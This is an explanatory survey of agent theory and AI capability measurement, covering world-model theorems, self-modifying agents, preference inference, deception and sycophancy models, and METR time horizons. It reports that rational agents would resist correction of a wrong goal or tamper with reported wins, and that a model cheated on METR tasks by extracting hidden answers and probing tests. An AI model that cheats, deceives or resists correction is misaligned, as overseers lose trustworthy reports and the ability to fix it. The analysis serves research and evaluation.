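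Adapting to changes in an environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose the temperature of a factory machine and the reading on its gauge always change in the same time step. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the temperature moves the gauge or the gauge controls the temperature. An agent needs only those probabilities to pursue goals while the factory stays unchanged. To adapt when somebody jams the gauge, it also needs to know which variable causes the other.

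### How much the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 assumes that the environment is finite, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent sees its full state. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The maintenance example violates this last assumption if the end of the shift is final. With unlimited time, the robot could always find an engineer eventually.

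Cifuentes removes the assumption that the agent sees everything, and finds that even an agent that observes nothing must reveal the transition probabilities if it bets well, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent may complete a goal without ever knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying probabilities.

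It is also hard to check that an agent meets the standard, because you have to compare its success rate with the best achievable, which depends on the same probabilities you hoped to recover. A success rate of 95% is enough to show that δ is at most 0.05 for that goal. But the informative bets are close to even, and on those a success rate of 50% could be close to the best achievable or could come from tossing a coin. Someone who wants to extract an unknown model therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the agent is competent.

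### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Anyone with unlimited access to the agent's choices could work out the model, but the agent may have no component that represents it. An agent may also have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that the procedure for extracting a model from its choices recovers little.

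The procedure recovers the true probabilities only if the agent succeeds in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent whose choices are nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. For such an agent, the procedure recovers the beliefs, with the same error bound.

A larger question is whether a competent agent must have an agent-like structure inside. This structure might consist of a world model, a representation of what the agent values, and a planner that uses the model to find actions leading to valued outcomes. Competence in a narrow range of environments doesn't require such a structure. For example, a robot can get out of any maze without loops by keeping one hand on the wall, which requires none of the three parts.

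A program can also pass all of Theorem 1's bets with little structure. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. The program could store a switch point for each combination, look up the relevant one to choose its first move, and then act at random. The table of switch points is a world model, but the program has no planner, and its goals come from outside.

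Meeting the standard on every goal of depth n is much harder. With only two states and two actions, there are 110,592 sequences of three sub-goals, and a goal can include any selection of them as alternatives. No program could store an answer for every goal, so it would have to work most of them out. That is a good reason to expect that a compact program that succeeds on all of them does something like planning. It doesn't show that the planning happens in a separate part that consults an explicit model.

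Nayebi proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must distinguish the same situations, though they may encode them differently. The result restricts what the agents remember but not how they reach their decisions.

A general theorem would take an agent's performance across many environments, its running time and the length of its program, and derive a minimum degree of agent-like structure. Limiting the program's length would exclude giant lookup tables. But there is no agreed way to measure agent-like structure, so nobody can yet state the theorem precisely enough to prove or refute it.

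## Safety arguments that change when the agent is imperfect

The world-model theorem holds even for agents that often fail, but many other arguments about advanced AI assume an agent that reasons and chooses perfectly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) suggests that systems approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent. A conclusion about perfectly rational agents is useful in practice only if it also roughly holds for agents that are almost perfectly rational, and some well-known conclusions don't.

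### Rewriting oneself

An AI system that can act in the world may find a way to change its own program. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent would not change its goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones.

Everitt and colleagues turned this into a theorem. In their model, every action consists of something the agent does in the world and the policy it will follow from the next step onwards. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1 and counts for γ times as much as the step before. With γ = 0.9, an agent's maximum total discounted utility is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

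Suppose a chess-playing agent discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the change:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it enters the command.
- An "ignorant" agent overlooks the effect on its own later choices. It is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident.
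- A "realistic" agent foresees the effect and judges it by its present utility function. It refuses, because its successor would stop trying to win.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will perform equally well by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a similar result for agents that change themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

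Under the theorem, the agent keeps its original utility function even if the designers got it wrong, in which case the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

### How a small error grows

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep this model but let the agent choose imperfectly. At the start, its plans may fall short of the best achievable expected utility by up to ε. A loss of x at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × x at step 1, so the agent can stay within its limit while losing much more later:

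average loss at step t ≤ min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

The loss here is the future utility the agent gives up from step t onwards, without the discount for the steps before t.

Suppose γ is 0.9, ε is 0.1, and the agent earns 1 for every step on which it works. It works for 44 steps and then turns itself into an agent that never works again. The loss measured from the start is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or 0.097, which is within the limit even though the agent loses everything it could have earned from step 45 onward.

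Making the agent more careful by cutting ε to 0.01 delays the point at which the bound allows a total loss by only 22 steps. A more patient agent gains more time. If γ is 0.99 and ε is still 1% of the maximum, the bound doesn't allow a total loss until about step 460.

Rare events provide another route to disaster. In the same example, suppose a certain signal has a 1% chance of appearing on the first step. The agent can plan to do nothing useful ever again if it sees the signal, because this lowers its expected utility by only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. (Tětek and colleagues give a similar example but attach the failure to the common signal, which would exceed the limit.)

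An agent that couldn't rewrite itself might also follow the rule "work for 44 steps, then stop", and it would look just as good when judged from the start. Tětek and colleagues rule this out by requiring their fixed agents to stay within ε in every situation they reach. This requirement is reasonable if the same decision procedure, with the same small errors, runs at every step. Self-modification is dangerous in their model because it can replace that procedure with a much worse one.

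### Four imperfections

The paper compares imperfect choice with three kinds of imperfect knowledge. An agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about what will happen next, or a discount factor γ lower than the correct one, γ*. In the table, k is the number of steps after which γ^k falls to one half. In the rows for utility and beliefs, ε is the largest error at any step.

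| Imperfection | Worst-case loss of future utility | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imperfect choice | min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) ) | ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9: 0.1 at step 1, 0.29 at step 11, all 10 from step 45 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1−γ) | ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9: 0.2 out of 10 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9: 1.65 out of 10 at any step |
| Too much discounting | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*) | γ = 0.9, γ* = 0.99: about 87 out of 100 at any step |

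Only the first loss grows with time. The other three agents choose perfectly by their own standards, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to them. Because they have no reason to switch to a policy they consider worse, a slightly wrong goal stays slightly wrong.

Imperfect choice does the most damage in the long run, but impatience can be worse from the beginning. An impatient agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 values seven good steps followed by nothing at 5.2, and seven empty steps followed by good ones forever at 4.8, so it takes the first option. At the correct discount factor of 0.99, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

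Designers may choose a low γ because planning far ahead takes too much computation. This makes the agent impatient and speeds up the deterioration caused by imperfect choice. If the designers care as little about the future as γ implies, the deterioration shouldn't trouble them, since the total loss measured from the start never exceeds ε.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decay like this. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that no human corrects it. Random errors might produce a different result, and they suggest studying the β model next. An agent that knew it was imperfect might be more reluctant to modify itself, although its reasoning about this would be imperfect too.

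### Learning goals from choices

Instead of writing a utility function by hand, designers can try to infer one from human behaviour. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. The usual method assumes that people follow the β formula with a uniform default, which gives

log [ P(x) / P(y) ] = β ( U(x) − U(y) )

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. The log odds are about 1, so β times the difference in utility is about 1. If β is positive, the person prefers tea. But β could also be −1, in which case the person prefers coffee but tends to choose the drink they like less. Researchers normally assume that β is positive, which excludes this possibility before they look at any data.

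The formula also treats mistakes as random, when many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a person wants to save money but gives in to temptation on eight days out of ten. An observer assumes that β is 1 and starts with even odds on whether the person values spending 1 unit more than saving, or 1 unit less. Each day of spending multiplies the odds that the person prefers spending by e, and each day of saving divides them by e. After ten days the odds are e⁶, or about 400 to 1, so the observer is nearly certain of the wrong answer, and more days of the same behaviour would make the observer more confident.

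### The same behaviour, opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem with negative β is completely general. The paper models a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

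For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An operator who stops the factory machine exactly when the warning light is on may be a good planner who wants to save money, or a perfectly bad planner who wants to waste money and always picks the action that wastes least. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the operator would do in every situation. Asking the operator doesn't help either if answers count as behaviour, because a perfectly bad planner would give misleading answers.

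This matters for a machine trying to help a person. Suppose it must choose between two options, one worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and cannot tell which is which. Picking one may lose 2 compared with the right choice, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret (the loss compared with the best choice) at least half of the worst possible.

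Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, isn't enough to identify a person's goals. They measure simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity). A program can turn any planner and reward function into their opposites by reversing two signs, which takes only a few extra bits. We therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite by preferring shorter programs.

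Some useless explanations are simpler still. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. If the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour is a million bits long, either explanation adds perhaps a few dozen bits. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because it has to produce the same behaviour.

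An explanation that people would find sensible also has to record which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. If recording this takes 1,000 more bits, a prior that halves with every bit gives the useless explanations about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much probability.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless explanations are simple, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is complex. They support the conjecture with evidence that human judgments of rationality are detailed and variable. For example, anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. Both results do depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, as does Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

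### Explicit models of human error

People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they must be using more than observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the extra beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The practical replies to their argument all add such assumptions.

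One reply is to model particular human errors. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and placing too much weight on the present. Suppose the person who keeps spending also signs up every January to have savings deducted from their salary. Under the β formula, these choices are evidence of opposite preferences. A model that includes the second bias can explain both with a single goal, because saving is easy to choose when the sacrifice lies in the future. But somebody has to list the biases, and an error missing from the list will still look like a preference.

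Researchers could also derive the errors from resource-rational analysis. If people's habits make the best use of limited brains, researchers could calculate which mistakes to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also point out that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) directly model the limit on a person's thinking. They assume that the person runs a step-by-step planning procedure and stops after a certain number of steps, called the inference budget. The observer infers the budget and the person's goal together.

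Suppose a chess player always finds a forced win in two moves but never one in four. The β formula fits this pattern poorly, because it predicts that very large mistakes, such as missing a win, are rare. Someone using it may wrongly infer that the player is erratic or doesn't much want to win. A model with a small budget predicts both the wins the player finds and the ones they miss.

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers mean from what they say, and predicting people's next moves in chess. It matched or outperformed models based on the β formula on all three tasks. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of players' skill and of how difficult the task was. This is useful evidence that the budgets measure something real, because nobody told the model how skilled the players were supposed to be. (In chess, of course,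 the goal is hardly in doubt.)

This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Jacob and colleagues assume that a planner searches for good outcomes but stops early. Such a planner is still trying to achieve its goal, so this excludes perfectly bad planners. The assumption seems reasonable for people, who have to plan well enough to stay alive and keep their jobs. It is harder to justify for an unfamiliar AI system, about which we have few shared intuitions.

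### Measuring whether behaviour has a goal

Some questions about an unfamiliar system can be answered without knowing which outcomes it prefers. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines an index called maximum entropy goal-directedness. To compute it for a given goal, one finds the value of β that best fits the system's behaviour and measures how much better the resulting model predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

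Suppose a robot at a junction takes the corridor to its charger 90% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that corridor a probability of 90%, which improves on an even guess by about 0.53 bits per choice. A robot that avoids the charger 90% of the time gets the same score, with a negative β, and one that turns at random scores zero. Evidence that a system's behaviour is strongly tied to its power supply would be useful whether the system seeks the charger or avoids it.

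Any fixed behaviour would score perfectly on the trivial goal of doing exactly what the agent does. The paper excludes this goal by allowing only goals about variables other than the agent's behaviour, such as the state of the environment.

The paper adapts inverse reinforcement learning algorithms to compute the index, either for one utility function or for a family of them, and tests them in small simulated environments. A hoped-for extension would apply the measure to goals defined over a neural network's internal activity, which would use more evidence than behaviour alone.

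### Learning with a model that can't be right

An agent may also fail because none of the models available to it is correct. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory from economics to this problem. In this theory, the agent acts, observes the results, and adopts the available model that fits them best, meaning the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of results. It then takes the best action according to that model. A behaviour can persist if it keeps producing evidence that seems to justify it.

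In their model of deception, an honest action always earns 10. Deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if someone detects it. Deception therefore pays only if the chance of detection is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45

The three agents in the table differ only in which chances of detection they can believe. The true chance is 80%, so deception loses 60 on average.

| Chances the agent can believe | Belief after repeated deception | What it then expects from deception | Long-run behaviour |
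| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10% | 10% | 80 | Always deceives |
| 10 to 60% | 60% | −20 | Can settle on honesty, but deception is not ruled out |
| 90 to 100% | 90% | −80 | Always honest |

The first agent is caught four times out of five and never learns, because it cannot believe the risk of detection is above 10%. The third would stay honest even if detection were impossible, and its honesty is trivial behaviour because no evidence about detection could change it. Neither agent's long-run behaviour depends on the true risk.

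The true risk of detection does matter to the second agent. If it were 20%, the agent could learn this by deceiving and would then have good reason to continue. If it were 80%, the agent would learn to stop after deceiving repeatedly. Xu and colleagues still count deception as possible in the long run, because an honest agent gets no evidence about detection and so nothing contradicts an optimistic belief. But an agent that remembered being caught would have no reason to become optimistic again. Under their theorem, any lasting behaviour must be on the list of possible ones, but some behaviours on the list may never occur.

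### Why honesty can lose when it pays better

The paper's other main example is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. Users approve of an agreeable answer with probability p_S and of an honest one with probability p_H. The agent can't represent these as separate numbers. It believes that agreement earns approval with some probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees in a share s of cases, the best-fitting value is

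θ = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H)

Suppose p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.8, so honesty is better. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, concludes that honesty would earn approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest learns that θ is 0.2 and stays honest. Occasional honesty isn't enough to change the first agent's behaviour, because an agent that agrees in 80% of cases learns that θ is 0.52 and still favours agreement.

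If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, neither behaviour lasts. Agreement works so badly that the agent expects honesty to work well, but then honesty works badly too. Honesty is the only possible long-run behaviour when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. An agent with a correct model would settle on honesty whenever p_H is higher than p_S. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to confident false statements, with fluency in place of agreement.

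They tested both examples on six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each run had 50 steps, and the model could see the last ten results. In the sycophancy test, models settled on honesty roughly where the theory predicts. They switched back and forth most often when both probabilities were low. But a much simpler rule, repeating whatever just earned approval and otherwise trying the alternative, would also produce frequent switching there, so the switching is weak evidence that the models hold the particular false belief described in the theory.

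The deception test used prompts to set upper and lower limits on a model's estimate of the risk of detection. Models prompted to be overconfident deceived nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain, and those prompted to be pessimistic almost never did. This shows that a prompt can override evidence from ten recent results, but not that models have such limits without the prompt. Models given the middle range deceived less as the risk rose, though often still more than they should have. Their short memory may partly explain this, because after ten honest steps it no longer contains any evidence about detection.

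Xu and colleagues recommend building AI systems that can't form the optimistic beliefs that would justify deception. This would make honesty robust in their example, but a designer would have to know in advance which beliefs are dangerous. An agent that can't accept evidence that one risk is low may also make poor decisions elsewhere.

### Gradual and sudden failures

Each of these arguments assumes a kind of perfection that rules out many alternatives. Perfect choice rules out bad successors, perfect planning rules out opposite goals, and a correct model rules out self-confirming false beliefs. The more of these alternatives a small imperfection allows, the faster the conclusion fails.

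For self-modification, the effect of imperfection depends on the time span. At any given step, the worst possible loss shrinks to zero as ε does, so the conclusion weakens gradually as ε grows. But for any ε above zero, there is some later step after which the guarantee no longer rules anything out, whereas a perfect agent's guarantee holds at every step. A system that runs for 20 steps between human checks is therefore in a much better position than one that runs indefinitely.

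If an observer knows how irrational an agent can be, inferences about its goals weaken gradually as its possible mistakes get larger. Suppose you know that a person never chooses an option more than 1 unit of utility worse than the best one available. If they choose tea over coffee, coffee can be at most 1 unit better, and a smaller limit would let you infer more about their tastes. But if you don't know of any limit, you can't infer from their choice which drink they prefer. This sudden failure comes from not knowing how rational the agent is, so it would occur even if the agent were perfect.

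Some conclusions still hold for imperfect agents but are much harder to reach in practice. Robert Aumann proved that perfect Bayesian reasoners who start from the same prior can't knowingly disagree. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) drops the shared prior and shows that two rational agents can still, with high probability, come close to agreement by exchanging messages. The bound on the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task, which is often far too large to be practical. If the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, they can still probably agree, but it takes exponentially longer.

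As the error in an agent's model grows, its payoff falls gradually, but its behavior can switch abruptly. Suppose the true chance of detection is 46% and the agent can't believe in any chance above 44%. It expects a payoff of 12 from deception, but the true expected payoff is 8, only 2 less than from honesty. The agent still deceives every time, while one that could believe the true figure would have reason to stop. If deception harms people in ways that the agent's payoff leaves out, an error of two percentage points is enough to cause all of that harm.

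## Capability scales applied to current AI systems

Nobody knows the best possible policy for repairing a large program or training a neural network, so researchers can't measure how far an AI system falls short of it and usually compare the system with people instead. The best-known scale of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR grades a task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the organisation's latest results, describes the procedure:

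1. Pay skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. Run the AI agent on every task six times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. Find the length at which the predicted chance is 50%, or 80%.

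The suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results automatically. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

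When METR first tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that the 80% horizon on the same tasks was only 25 minutes. These two points imply that k is about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
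| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The top row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks had faulty tests that rejected every correct answer, even a perfect agent would score 98%.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance of success varies between them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, like a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who already knew the code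 would often need much less time.

### Success compared with what?

A time horizon resembles the pair of failure rate and goal depth in the world-model theorem, since both combine a level of reliability with a length. But METR measures an agent's absolute success rate, while the theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy. Suppose a faulty test rejects half of all correct solutions at random. An agent that always solves the task would have a 50% success rate by METR's measure, but its failure rate δ would be 0 because no policy could do better.

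The theorem's standard also applies to each goal separately, whereas METR fits a curve to an average. If some policy could complete even one task that GPT-5 always fails, GPT-5's δ over the whole suite is 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing about its world model.

Goal depth and time horizon also measure length differently. A very deep goal can consist mostly of repeated attempts at the same thing, but METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them in parallel. It looks for tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Time horizon is therefore a better guide than goal depth to whether an agent can keep a long piece of work on track, although it has no accompanying theorem.

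### Too few long tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used to measure the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. An agent that completes nearly all of them would produce much the same data whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Estimates of shorter horizons can also depend on a handful of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. It also points out that developers train their models on similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which may raise the horizon more than it raises ability elsewhere. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January,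 GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by about 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates were still within the old confidence intervals, which were wide.

The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because if every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, which is about five months of progress at the recent doubling time of four months. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the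 doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

### When a model cheats

The uncertainty was much larger when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model's horizon depends on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

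| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

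Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding cheating runs removes several of the long tasks that METR most needs. METR considered none of the three resulting numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

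I think cheating is a problem for any scale that uses only outcomes. Cheating should count against a model when assessing what it could do for an honest purpose, but when assessing what it could do to get around a security system, the ability to find and exploit a flaw in the test is part of the capability being assessed.

METR has since changed its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress continued on tasks that a program can check, but models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR had models design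 new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Benchmarks and real work

Companies have begun to publish how well their agents do ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

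Agents' success rate also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 35% on launching one and 25% on writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single success rate for "AI research" would hide this variation. All three kinds of work come from one company in one field.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that METR's scale greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. It puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours at 80% in early 2026, 15 times the OpenAI figure.

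Some of this gap comes from timing different people. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR times, so a METR task of two and a half hours might take an expert 15 minutes. The comparison also mixes different models. But METR agrees with the main point. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do the scoring. The horizon is best read as a measure of progress on well-specified tasks, and finding out how much office work an agent can take over requires a separate measurement.

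### The model and its harness

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and selects the input it receives at each step. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can matter. It puts an agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve essentially all of the games.

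In September 2026, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard harness deletes a model's reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions.

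Bounded optimality raised the same question of what counts as the machine. The standard score is the fairer comparison with other models if the machine is the model alone, but the higher score is more relevant if the machine is everything a user can run, since that includes the memory. For safety analysis, I would use the higher score whenever users can get or build a harness like that, because the analysis depends on what the whole system can achieve.

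METR's horizons also measure a model together with its harness. Before its main runs, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness and fixes obvious problems. A better harness could therefore give the same model a longer horizon than the one METR published.

A single score for a whole system doesn't show which part failed. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose five scores, each between 0 and 1, for how well an agent responds to context, keeps track of earlier events, combines its tools, changes its plans after feedback and monitors itself. A tester finds the scores by changing the task and observing the effect, for example by inserting a fact that contradicts a later one, or by checking whether the agent does better with all its tools than with the best single one. Upreti and colleagues predict that agents with the same overall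 success rate but different profiles will fail in different situations, but they have not yet tested this.

### Irrational or misaligned?

An AI system may give a bad answer because it has the wrong goal or because it pursues the right goal badly. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to measure the second kind of failure in language models. They adapt the measure that Qian and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning:

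rational value risk = average utility of the rational answers − average utility of the model's answers

For mathematics and programming problems, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. Qian and He assume that a rational reasoner would always be correct, so the gap is the model's error rate. By default, they sampled 64 answers per problem. The table gives their results for school-level problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH) and recent contests (MathArena).

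| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MathArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.530 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.913 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.139 | 0.342 | 0.992 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.042 | 0.062 | 0.885 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.431 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | – | 0.414 |

The first four models date from 2024. The differences among the last three are too small to rank them, because each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1.

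Qian and He also measured Tülu-3-8B's gap after each of three stages of training. On MATH, the gap was 0.724 after the model learned to imitate good answers. It fell to 0.361 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 0.342 after training with rewards for verifiably correct answers. On MathArena, it stayed at about 0.99. They conclude that training a model towards the right values reduces irrationality but doesn't remove it.

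More computation narrowed the gap without further training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each MATH problem several times and took the most common answer, raising the number of answers from 2 to 32 cut its gap from 0.451 to 0.212. Longer reasoning had diminishing returns. Tülu's gap on GSM8K was 0.858 with no reasoning, 0.152 with 256 tokens of reasoning, and 0.123 with 2,048.

These experiments show how often models are wrong more convincingly than they show whether irrationality or bad values are the cause. A model that can't solve a problem has exactly the same gap as one that solves it but deliberately gives a wrong answer. Comparing training stages doesn't separate the two causes either, because a stage may teach a model mathematics as well as change what it aims for.

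In their definition, Qian and He compare a model with the best answers that any setting of its parameters would produce, which is close to bounded optimality. In their mathematics experiments, however, they compare it with a perfect score. Suppose a small model could solve 40% of the contest problems with the best possible parameters, but actually solves 1%. The study would report a gap of 0.99, but 0.60 of that would be due to the model's size.

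The conversational tests come closer to separating the two failures. A judge compares each answer with one that people preferred, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Nobody knows the rational answer, so Qian and He substitute answers from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On one set of conversations, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 0.208 when another DeepSeek model was the judge and 0.034 when Qwen2.5-7B was the judge.

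The small model may mostly produce what it prefers but have different preferences from the outside judge, in which case most of the gap comes from a difference in values. But Qian and He suspect that models favour their own answers, which would also shrink the gap, since a model that approved of everything it wrote would look perfectly rational by this test.

### Thresholds in particular domains

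AI developers base their safety rules on particular dangers rather than on a general measure of rationality. For each danger, their frameworks describe a level of capability that requires stronger precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and another for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Business Standard describes this level as the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits against well-defended systems, largely without help. During testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome. OpenAI responded by restricting the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. In June, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement, because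 it didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research.

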